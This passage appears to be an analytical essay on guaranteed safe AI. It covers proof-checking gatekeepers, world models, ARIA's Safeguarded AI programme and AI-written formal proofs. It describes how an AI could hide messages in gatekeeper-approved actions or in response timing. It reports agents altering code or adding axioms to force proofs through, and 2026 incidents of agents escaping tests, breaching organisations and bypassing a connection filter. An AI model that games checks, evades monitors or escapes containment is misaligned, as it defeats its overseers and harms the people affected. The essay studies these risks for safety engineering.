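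A robot that hands out medicine shows both effects. An elderly man needs two tablets a day, and taking eight or more in one day would be dangerous. If the model assumes that he always swallows his tablets at once, the proof is easy, because he never takes more than two a day. The theorem stops applying if he starts saving them in a drawer.

In a more cautious model, he can on any day swallow any number of the tablets he has, so he could save everything the robot has given him and take it all at once. To be provably safe, the robot may give him no more than seven tablets in total, so it has to stop before the end of the fourth day, which leaves him without treatment. If the specification also requires that he keep receiving his medicine, no policy can satisfy it.

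The designers can fix the proof by changing what the robot does. If it gives him two tablets each day and, before leaving, takes back any he hasn't swallowed, he can't stockpile them. The proof now assumes that the robot can tell whether he has swallowed the tablets and that he has no other source of them. Either assumption may be false, but both are much easier to test than a theory of his mind.

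For an AI that gives advice, such a check is harder to find, and choosing *B* raises the same difficulty as the broad rule for the DNA synthesiser. If *B* contains every possible use of an answer, hardly any useful answer is provably safe, but if it contains only normal uses, the proof doesn't cover malicious users. The AI may also persuade people to do things they would not otherwise have done, so a *B* based on their behaviour before they talked to it could be too small.

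In response to the objection that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in many of the worst scenarios. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody could predict people well enough, but the AI's own model might be a network that nobody understands. The AI also has an easier task, since a fraudster needs to predict only the victim he has picked, while someone who wants a guarantee has to cover everyone the fraudster might approach.

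### What societies use instead of proof

People trust surgeons, pilots and bank clerks without having proved any theorem about their brains. Societies limit what each person may do, supervise some of their work and hold them liable for the damage they cause. A bank may require two employees with different keys to open its vault. If the lock works and nobody steals or copies a key, one employee cannot open the vault alone, whatever happens in her brain. A trainee surgeon operates with a senior colleague in the room. A driver who injures someone may have to pay damages or go to prison.

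These arrangements show that people can rely on a mind without proof that it will behave well, by using other safeguards. They don't show that the same safeguards would be enough for AI. The safeguards have a mixed record even with people, since fraud, malpractice and abuse of power still happen.

Some of the safeguards work less well on software. Suppose two clerks each wrongly approve a certain kind of fraudulent payment one time in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both to approve reduces the chance that such a payment goes through to one in a million. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, in which case the chance remains one in 1,000.

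Supervision requires someone who can follow the work and has time to stop it. A senior surgeon can do this in an operating theatre, but a person who checks thousands of lines of code an hour will miss things. Liability works partly because people fear losing money or freedom. Fining the company that runs an AI gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't deter the AI unless training has made the AI care about such penalties.

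Of the safeguards used for people, limits on authority carry over best to AI systems, because they don't depend on what the holder wants or understands. A bank vault that requires two keys still requires both when a program holds one of them. The bank must then also make sure that the program can't get the other key by deceiving the clerk who has it.

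## Checking each proposed action instead of the network

Engineers can leave a neural network opaque and place a small program, called a gatekeeper, between it and the world. The network only proposes actions, and the gatekeeper allows only those proven to meet the specification. Step (b) of the objection is then much weaker, because nobody has to predict what the network will propose.

### From proof-carrying code to gatekeepers

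Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, applies this kind of check to whole programs. Suppose a phone maker wants to run programs written by strangers, and publishes a policy that no program may read memory outside its own block. A programmer sends the phone some code and a proof that the code obeys the policy. The phone uses the code to determine what must be proved, then checks the proof step by step. If the program reads through a list of 100 entries, for example, the proof must show that the position it reads is always between 0 and 99.

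If an attacker alters the code on its way to the phone, the phone rejects the program unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case the program still obeys the policy.

Nobody can supply a proof about an entire large network, but a runtime shield can test each action that a learned controller chooses and replace any that could lead to a safety violation. The safety proof is about the shield, so it holds even if the controller chooses badly.

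Gatekeepers for more capable AI combine the two ideas. Omohundro described one in a comment under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the proposals. A language model can do any computation, but it must supply a solution to a problem and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails.

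### A tank that must not overfill

Suppose a network controls the pump that fills a tank, and the level must never exceed 10. At each step, the network proposes adding a nonnegative amount *u*. The gatekeeper reads the level *L* and computes *L* + *u*. If the result is at most 10, the pump adds *u*. Otherwise the gatekeeper applies a fallback, which is to add nothing.

The tank is at 8 and the network proposes adding 3. That would raise the level to 11, so the gatekeeper blocks the addition and the tank stays at 8.

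The invariant is *L* ≤ 10. Suppose it holds before some step. If the gatekeeper accepts the proposal, the new level is *L* + *u*, which it has already checked is at most 10. If it refuses, the level doesn't change. Either way, the invariant holds after the step, so by induction it holds after any number of steps.

This proof doesn't depend on how the network chose *u*. It covers a network of any size, including one that proposes random numbers or one that an attacker has trained to flood the building. The operator can also replace the network without a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues see an economic advantage here, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new system, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests every time.

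The proof doesn't show that the network is useful. If the network proposes 3 at every step, the gatekeeper rejects every proposal and the tank stays at 8 forever.

Suppose the sensor reads 1 too low, so it shows 7 when the tank's level is 8. The network proposes 3 again, the gatekeeper computes 7 + 3 = 10 and accepts, and the level rises to 11. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to a tank whose sensor is accurate.

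If engineers know that the sensor never reads more than 1 below the true level, they can add a margin. When the sensor shows *r*, the true level is at most *r* + 1, so the gatekeeper should accept *u* only if *r* + 1 + *u* ≤ 10. At a reading of 7, it rejects anything above 2. This version is safe for every error up to 1, even if the error changes from step to step.

The margin doesn't help if the network can alter the sensor's calibration. The gatekeeper also doesn't restrict actions that bypass it. For example, if the network can send email, it might persuade a worker to open a valve by hand.

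### When doing nothing is unsafe

Adding nothing is a safe fallback only because the tank has no other inflow. Suppose a stream also adds as much as 1 at each step. A tank at 10 can then reach 11 even if the pump adds nothing. The plant has a drain, which takes one step to open and then removes 2 per step.

The gatekeeper now has to check whether the drain could still keep the tank safe after the proposed action. The drain could do so from a level of 9, because the level rises to at most 10 while the drain opens and then falls by at least 1 per step. From a higher level, the tank might pass 10 before the drain opens. The gatekeeper therefore accepts *u* only if *L* + *u* + 1 ≤ 9. Otherwise it opens the drain and returns control to the network once the level is at most 9. The new invariant is that the level is at most 9 whenever the network is in control, and at most 10 at all times.

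Ammann describes one such design, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler, more conservative controller could still bring it back to safety. Each check covers only the next step or two, but the guarantee can extend over any number of steps. This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods, provided that people can verify the simpler controller.

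Finding a fallback can be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so they want every system to have a trustworthy backup suited to its use. In their example, a self-driving car has a full set of rules for the conditions its designers modelled and a smaller core of safety rules for all other conditions. The right fallback is much less clear for an AI that negotiates contracts or manages a research laboratory.

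### World models and verifiers

The tank example has all three components of guaranteed safe AI. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10, the world model is the equation that predicts the next level, and the verifier is the gatekeeper's calculation plus the induction behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank both world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the tank.

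| Level | World model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The network learned from records of past fillings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts the level after each action |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | AI proposes many sets of equations, and engineers test whether it gives enough weight to their own |
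| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every equation for the pump and pipes |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | A proof derives the equations from physics, with limits on the error |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The rule concerns only the commands sent to the pump |

One system can combine several levels. Its designers might have excellent models of its machinery and much weaker models of the people around it.

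Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it may be much easier to understand the world model than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays chess well. A gatekeeper that blocks illegal moves needs only the rules, however strange the player's reasoning is. But chess has a complete written list of rules, and no such list exists for a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question, in each field, whether the world model is easier to understand than the AI.

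Their scale for verifiers starts with ordinary testing:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests: improvised, then standardised, then randomly varied |
| 4 and 5 | Automated searches for failures, first from outside the system and then using its internal states |
| 6 and 7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
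| 8 | The same, with a figure for how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. By the time somebody has to decide whether to use the system, a search at level 6 may still have missed the one dangerous input. The tank's verifier reaches level 10 because the proof takes a few lines.

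### Whether a probability is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI to allow an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit if the estimate converges with more computation. Dickson wrote that supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly hope for proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. As a commenter pointed out to Dickson, this isn't accurate for Dalrymple and colleagues.

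In reply, Dickson cited the 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, which hardly mentions probability until its list of open problems. Dickson's reading of that paper is reasonable. But Dickson also claimed that even a level 0 verifier would count as providing a guarantee under the 2024 definition. It would not, because the definition requires a quantitative guarantee and a level 0 verifier produces none.

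Dickson argued more convincingly that a DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time offers little reassurance, because one failure could be catastrophic and attackers will keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Dickson concluded that serious threats require guarantees very close to 100%, and invited readers to suggest a weaker guarantee that would still be interesting.

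The arithmetic supports Dickson here, although very close to 100% is not certainty. If each attempt has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is at most one in 1,000. A gatekeeper with a proven limit like that would still be extremely valuable.

The engineer can make the tank's guarantee much stronger, without a more detailed model of the tank, by installing a second sensor and having the gatekeeper use the higher reading. If the sensors' faults are independent, both will rarely read too low at once. Dickson also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%, since both would require detailed simulations of the AI and its surroundings. This is wrong for the tank but probably right for a claim like "this AI will never escape human control", because nobody has a model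 that would support even 50%.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that this framework only moves the problem into the world model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. Some of this uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, such as a limit on the chance of an error at each step. The rest is Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can assign a probability, so the proof has to cover every possibility, as it did for the man who might save up his tablets. Similarly, the margin for the tank's sensor covers every error up to 1.

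Ammann expands on this reply, explaining that a world model, like the bounds on a network's outputs, must be sound but need not be exact. It can over-approximate the real system, including everything the system can do and perhaps more.

Ammann applies this to Dickson's claim that predicting the harm from a virus would require simulating a human body. Ammann argues that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to confirm that no pair lets the virus in. They would need to model only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Ammann acknowledges that requiring this proof would also block some useful gene therapies.

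This check would be far easier than simulating a body, though Ammann says the larger screening system built on it is beyond current capabilities. The check would prove less than the broad rule for DNA synthesisers requires, because a product could do harm without entering a cell by itself.

Another of Ammann's examples is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that the simplification has no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that such models can be useful, not that they are sound.

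The other main reply is that every strategy for making AI safe makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. A developer who relies on testing, for example, assumes that users will behave much like the testers, often without writing this down. The reply is correct, but it shows only that guaranteed safe AI is no worse than other strategies in this respect, not that any particular world model is accurate.

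Moving a problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. For the tank, engineers only have to measure a level, which they know how to do, instead of predicting a network. For a chatbot, they would have to predict how millions of people will respond to its answers, which is probably no easier than predicting the network. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend heavily on what individual people do. It suits well-understood subjects that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

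Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that supporters discuss well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He called the proposals vaporware (products that people announce but never deliver) and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way. Ammann argues that the work is important because many narrow applications could together protect power, water and transport, and because gatekeepers could make it safe to use AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly. That is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it isn't the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

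### Watching for a wrong model

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to the backup if the two differ. Hatfield-Dodds thought this an excellent idea, but was not quite right to say it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, and the monitor can detect some cases in which it isn't.

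Suppose the tank's sensor works properly at first, then starts to read 1 too low. The reading drops from 8 to 7 although nobody has drained the tank. The model doesn't predict this drop, so the monitor stops the pump. But if the sensor has read 1 too low from the start, the monitor doesn't detect the error. The reading is 7, the pump adds 3, and the model predicts 10. The sensor then shows 10, although the true level is 11. Detecting this fault requires an independent measurement, such as a second sensor or a dipstick.

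### Messages hidden in approved actions

An AI could also send hidden messages through actions that meet the specification. In the first tank example, with the level at 8, the gatekeeper accepts both 1.37 and 1.38. A network could encode instructions in the decimals for another program that reads the pump's records.

Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to give the answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, the gatekeeper can limit the number of choices. If it accepts only 0, 1 or 2 at the tank, each accepted proposal conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

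Commenters pointed out two gaps. Information adds up over repeated use, so 1,000 one-bit answers could convey a 1,000-bit message, and an AI could send further information through the time it takes to answer. One sceptic asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks whose solutions people can prove to be both correct and unique. Most useful requests, such as those for a business plan or a medical opinion, have many acceptable answers.

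### Learning the world model from data

People can write a world model for a tank by hand, but may need AI to learn one for more complicated systems. Many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the 2024 paper, has proposed a "Cautious Scientist AI" that would consider many theories of the world and give each a probability based on the evidence. A system that only estimates probabilities this way, and takes no actions, can serve as an oracle for a gatekeeper.

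Suppose two theories describe a new pump. Under theory A, it always adds the right amount. Under theory B, its valve sticks half the time and lets in 1 extra. The oracle initially gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. The tank is at 8, the sensor is accurate, and the network proposes adding 2. Under A the level reaches 10, which is safe. Under B it has a 50% chance of reaching 11, which is unsafe. The average probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the highest acceptable probability is one in 1,000, the gatekeeper blocks the action.

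The engineers then run the pump ten times with the tank nearly empty, and the valve never sticks. This result has a probability of 1 under theory A and (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, under theory B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B falls to about 0.0001. The average probability of a violation is now about 0.00005, so the gatekeeper accepts the same proposal.

This average gives an upper bound on the true risk. Let *w* be the probability that the oracle gives to the true theory, *p* the probability of harm under that theory, and *q* the average over all theories. The true theory contributes *wp* to the average and no theory contributes a negative amount, so *q* ≥ *wp* and *p* ≤ *q*/*w*. If *q* is one in 100,000 and *w* is at least one in 100, the true risk is at most one in 1,000.

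Nobody knows which theory is true, so *w* is unknown. If B is true and the engineers were lucky ten times, *w* is about 0.0001 and the bound on *p* is 0.5, which is correct but useless. A more cautious gatekeeper uses the worst prediction of any theory whose probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, theory B still counts, so the gatekeeper refuses the action. A lower threshold makes the gatekeeper safer but also makes it refuse more harmless actions.

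Neither rule works if the true theory isn't on the list. For example, if every theory assumes the sensor is accurate, pump tests that rely on the sensor will never lead the oracle to predict the fault, however many are run.

For realistic problems, nobody can calculate the probabilities of all the theories exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them, using methods such as generative flow networks, which learn to produce theories in proportion to their probability. More training should bring the approximations closer to the exact probabilities, and it can continue while the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues would also favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people can inspect them.

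This partly brings back the problem that gatekeepers were supposed to avoid, because the guarantee now depends on how accurate a neural network's estimates are. An AI that searches for plans the gatekeeper will accept may find plans whose risk the oracle underestimates. The oracle has a narrower task than the AI it checks, and people can test its probabilities against events, but its estimates converge only with unlimited computing, so they do not yet put a bound on the risk.

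### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate gatekeepers in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. Work began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The three parts of the original plan were mathematical tools, machine learning to use them, and applications. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), ARIA was offering £18 million in June 2025 for a single team to lead the machine-learning part.

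ARIA cancelled that competition before choosing a team. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon produce many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

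ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round continued. According to ARIA's programme website, *Safeguarded AI*, the projects were meant to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for gatekeepers in general, because anyone who can download a model can run it without one.

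Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, Ammann explained that the original plan had been to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

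The tools are still under development. They include a common language for models that mix software, physical processes and chance, and a database that can be set to reject theorems without valid proofs. Other tools will help people check specifications and assumptions, which Ammann expects to become what people mainly have to trust once AI does most of the proving. Researchers on one early project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes those workers described. Gatekeepers remain a possible application, since the new plan includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But ARIA hasn't reported a gatekeeper operating around a frontier model in its published updates, so Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration still stands.

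By November 2025, Dalrymple had clearly changed his view of what to build. He wanted a broader set of tools that general-purpose AI could use, and results sooner, because he expected AI to change society sooner. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. He did not abandon the case for mathematical guarantees in the interview, and ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. The explicit retreat from an early consensus on gatekeepers came in Ammann's document, after Dalrymple had stepped down as director.

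Ammann's document also bears on whether verification could replace alignment. The programme is based on the assumption that AI can speed up verification without anyone having to trust the AI blindly. But Ammann writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The document also lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

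## Limiting verification to named properties of software, hardware and infrastructure

ARIA's move towards cybersecurity brought its programme close to an aim Omohundro described in 2024. When the reader asked him about the brain, he said he was working on a different problem, protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to an attacker's sensors, and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. For each system, engineers would write a formal model and a list of events that must never happen, such as the release of a secret key. They would then prove that no adversary in a specified class can cause any of these events.

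The reader had understood the 2023 paper this way, but thought Omohundro's later writing also claimed that people could verify the behaviour of the AGI itself. After Omohundro clarified this, the reader accepted verification as a potentially useful supplement to alignment. Dickson took a similar position in the critique, and recommended further work on tools that verify code because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works. All three could therefore support much of the same engineering, while disagreeing about how much it would improve safety.

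### What engineers would prove

Many attacks exploit programs that read or write outside the memory set aside for them. Suppose a server stores a 64-byte message next to a secret key, and sends users as many bytes of the message as they request. A user who requests 200 bytes receives the key as well. To rule this out, a proof must show that the program never reads past the message's 64 bytes, however many the user requests. Engineers can state this property without knowing the user's intentions.

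Access control is also easy to specify, but engineers must carefully define which attackers the proof covers. Suppose a login program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. Engineers can prove that it never accepts a wrong password. But a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the delay can find an eight-letter password with at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. To rule out this attack, engineers must also prove that every guess takes the same time to check.

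Proofs about cryptography depend on assumptions about what the adversary can compute. Most systems in use rely on problems that experts believe are too hard to solve, such as factorising very large numbers. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the theorems cover only adversaries who can't solve them. Omohundro worries that AI will find faster methods, and would like wider use of information-theoretic cryptography, which withstands unlimited computing power. In the simplest example, the sender adds a random key bit *k* to each message bit *m* and transmits the remainder after dividing the sum by 2. If *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the transmitted bit, whatever *m* is. An eavesdropper who doesn't know *k* therefore learns nothing about *m*. But each message needs a new secret key as long as the message.

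Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", physical devices that can be proved to meet a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key and a graphics processor that runs only programs with proofs attached. Each device would use a "provable contract", a secure component that checks a formal rule before the device acts. The synthesiser that makes only signed sequences would work this way. Other rules would govern changes to these rules, for example by requiring a vote before anyone adds a signing authority. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the processors that run AGI and the factories that make those processors.

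These devices depend on chips that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this to disable a device. Sensitive sensors will also cause false alarms. If an electrical grid has 10,000 protected controllers, and each has one false alarm per million hours on average, about 88 controllers will erase their keys every year without any attack. The operator would need spares or a way to restore the keys, and attackers could then target the restoration procedure.

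Verification would be one layer of protection among several. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supported it as part of a portfolio of methods. Hypothesis, a software library Hatfield-Dodds maintained, tests a stated property on many randomly generated inputs. A programmer could use it to look for cases where the server sends more than 64 bytes, which takes minutes, and write a proof later if the server is important enough. Neither method would stop a thief who logs in with a stolen password, but alarms may detect the thief and limits on each account can reduce the damage.

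### How to state a limited claim

A properly limited verification claim names the system, the property, the assumptions about the system's surroundings, the class of adversary, the time horizon and the remaining risk. If any of these is missing, people may read the claim too broadly.

Some claims in the 2023 paper need this treatment, such as the one about an AGI that never escapes. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine synthesisers that won't operate and drones that won't fly without proofs of safety. The table turns these three ideas into claims that engineers could try to prove or measure, using illustrative figures.

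| | "The AGI never escapes" | "The synthesiser is safe" | "The drone never harms anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One version of a sandbox (software that confines other programs), with fixed settings, on one type of server | One model of synthesiser with one version of its control software | The flight controller of one model of drone |
| Property | Programs inside send data out only through one recorded channel | The machine makes only sequences with a valid signature | The drone stays inside a mapped region |
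| Assumptions | The server works as modelled, and staff add no other connection | The signing key is secret, and nobody can forge signatures | The position reading is wrong by at most 5 metres, the brakes work, and wind stays below a stated speed |
| Adversary class | Any program inside the sandbox, with no physical access and no human helper | Anyone who can submit sequences or open the case with listed tools | Anyone who can send radio commands but can't falsify the position reading |
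| Time horizon | One year, or until the software, settings or server change | Five years from manufacture | One flight of up to 30 minutes |
| Remaining risk | Harmful messages in the permitted channel, and hardware faults | Dangerous sequences that the authority signs by mistake, and other machines | Injuries inside the region, and a one-in-a-million chance per flight that an assumption fails |

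The sandbox claim covers every program inside the sandbox, however capable, so it doesn't need to mention AGI. But it is still true if a program sends a persuasive message through the permitted channel, so it is much weaker than the original claim.

The drone's property is precise enough to calculate a safe margin. Suppose the drone flies at up to 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At top speed, it travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, or 30 metres in total. Because the position reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the controller must start reacting by the time the reading is 35 metres from the boundary. A drone that satisfies this property could still fall on someone inside the region.

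The time horizon matters because small risks add up over many flights, as small errors do over many steps. If an operator runs 1,000 flights a day and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year could be as high as about 30%, assuming failures are independent.

Writing claims in this form also lets engineers combine them. The sandbox's makers assume that the server works as modelled, and the server's manufacturer can support that assumption with a separate claim. If nobody has made a claim about what the staff will connect, the operator can see the gap and knows what to inspect.

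### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Omohundro's plan needs proofs to take much less work, because people have so far written them only for high-stakes software. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, measured how often AI models could write a program and prove that it met a given formal specification. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the correct sum. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

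Success varied by language. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, use automatic solvers for much of the proof, whereas in Lean the AI has to construct it more explicitly. *AlgoVeri* (2026) made a fairer comparison by setting the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Later studies used newer models or different tasks, so the rows in this table don't form a single trend:

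| Task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program and proof from a specification, 2025 | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| The same for 77 classical algorithms, February 2026 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Write and prove a whole project, August 2026 | Not tested | Not tested | 27 of 43 |
| Prove existing short programs correct, October 2026 | Not tested | 49 of 50 | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems |

Bursuc and colleagues also reported that the success rate on an easier task, restoring missing hints in Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) clarifies that the 96% counts every program that at least one model verified. The best single model verified about 89%.

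The perfect score in October comes from Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Their company, Asymptotic, makes the verifier they tested. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, proved every theorem about 1,007 programming-contest solutions. The median cost per proof was $1.20, the median time was 3.4 minutes, and the whole run cost $1,792. In May 2026, the benchmark's creators had reported a best proof score of 13.95%, from GPT-5.5.

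Better models explain only part of this improvement. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit a Lean proof up to 40 times and revise it after each error. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Those proofs were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The Lean result is more convincing because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

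Whole projects are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, or about 63 each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. If its failures had been spread at random, an average project would have had about a 0.02% chance of being completed (0.873⁶³). Instead, the failures were concentrated in difficult projects, where many specifications depended on the same undiscovered invariants. A high overall proof rate therefore doesn't mean that the hardest part of a system is nearly done.

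AI agents directed by people have helped verify a complete operating system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of proof (roughly 240 per line of the kernel), and uncovered 11 bugs. The theorem is about the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler. It covers several processor cores running at once, power failures, and arbitrary unverified programs running under the kernel's control.

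One consequence is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. This theorem is a safety property, so a machine that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run the system and see that it prints the answer.

AI can also translate older proofs into new languages. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but the agents started from a finished design and proof, so the two figures measure different work.

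### When the proof is valid but the program is wrong

A verifier can accept most programs while proving very little about them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method for generating verified programs and ran it with a newer model. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program stops, not whether its answer was correct in general.

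A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless if the specification requires too little. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that always answers 0 can be proved to meet it. Vempaty and colleagues built a system to reject proofs that don't refer to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

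Specifications can also omit speed. *AxDafny*, a system that writes verified Dafny programs, solved 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. According to *AxDafny* (2026), only six of the 52 solutions passed the original tests when translated into Python, while 44 exceeded the time limit and two used too much memory. This may be a safety problem for infrastructure, because a correct instruction to open a circuit breaker could arrive too late to be useful.

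AI agents sometimes try to cheat when they can't find a proof. While working on the xv6 kernel, one agent changed the code to make a proof succeed, and on another attempt an agent added an axiom. Neither trick worked, because the agents couldn't change the official code and an automatic check listed every axiom the main theorem relied on. The researchers then discovered that the original statement was unprovable because the kernel had a bug. To benefit from untrusted proof-writers, people therefore have to specify the code, the theorem and the permitted axioms in advance, and check that nobody has altered them.

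### Whether Dickson's prediction has held up

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with the harder work of modelling the world and specifying what is safe. AI now clearly does help with proofs. On the contest benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92% of the problems in its first attempt but adequate specifications for only 48%. Proofs were its weakest step at that point, at 14%, but AI can now prove all of these programs correct from existing specifications, so writing the specification looks like the harder step.

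The larger projects also support Dickson. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan themselves and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, because the automatic checks can show that a specification is impossible to satisfy but not that it expresses what people want.

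However, the lack of good models matters much less for the narrower aim. The xv6 proof uses an existing formal description of the RISC-V processor, which the researchers extended with models of memory and devices. Such a description is possible because engineers design processors to follow written rules. Trying to prove things from it also exposed one of its errors. No similar description exists for a human body or a society. Dickson's prediction is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon make the broad guarantees possible, but a weak reason to doubt proofs about kernels, compilers and access control.

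### What the incidents of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted outside the environments where their developers were testing or training them. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training got past a filter on outside connections and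 contacted a chatbot.

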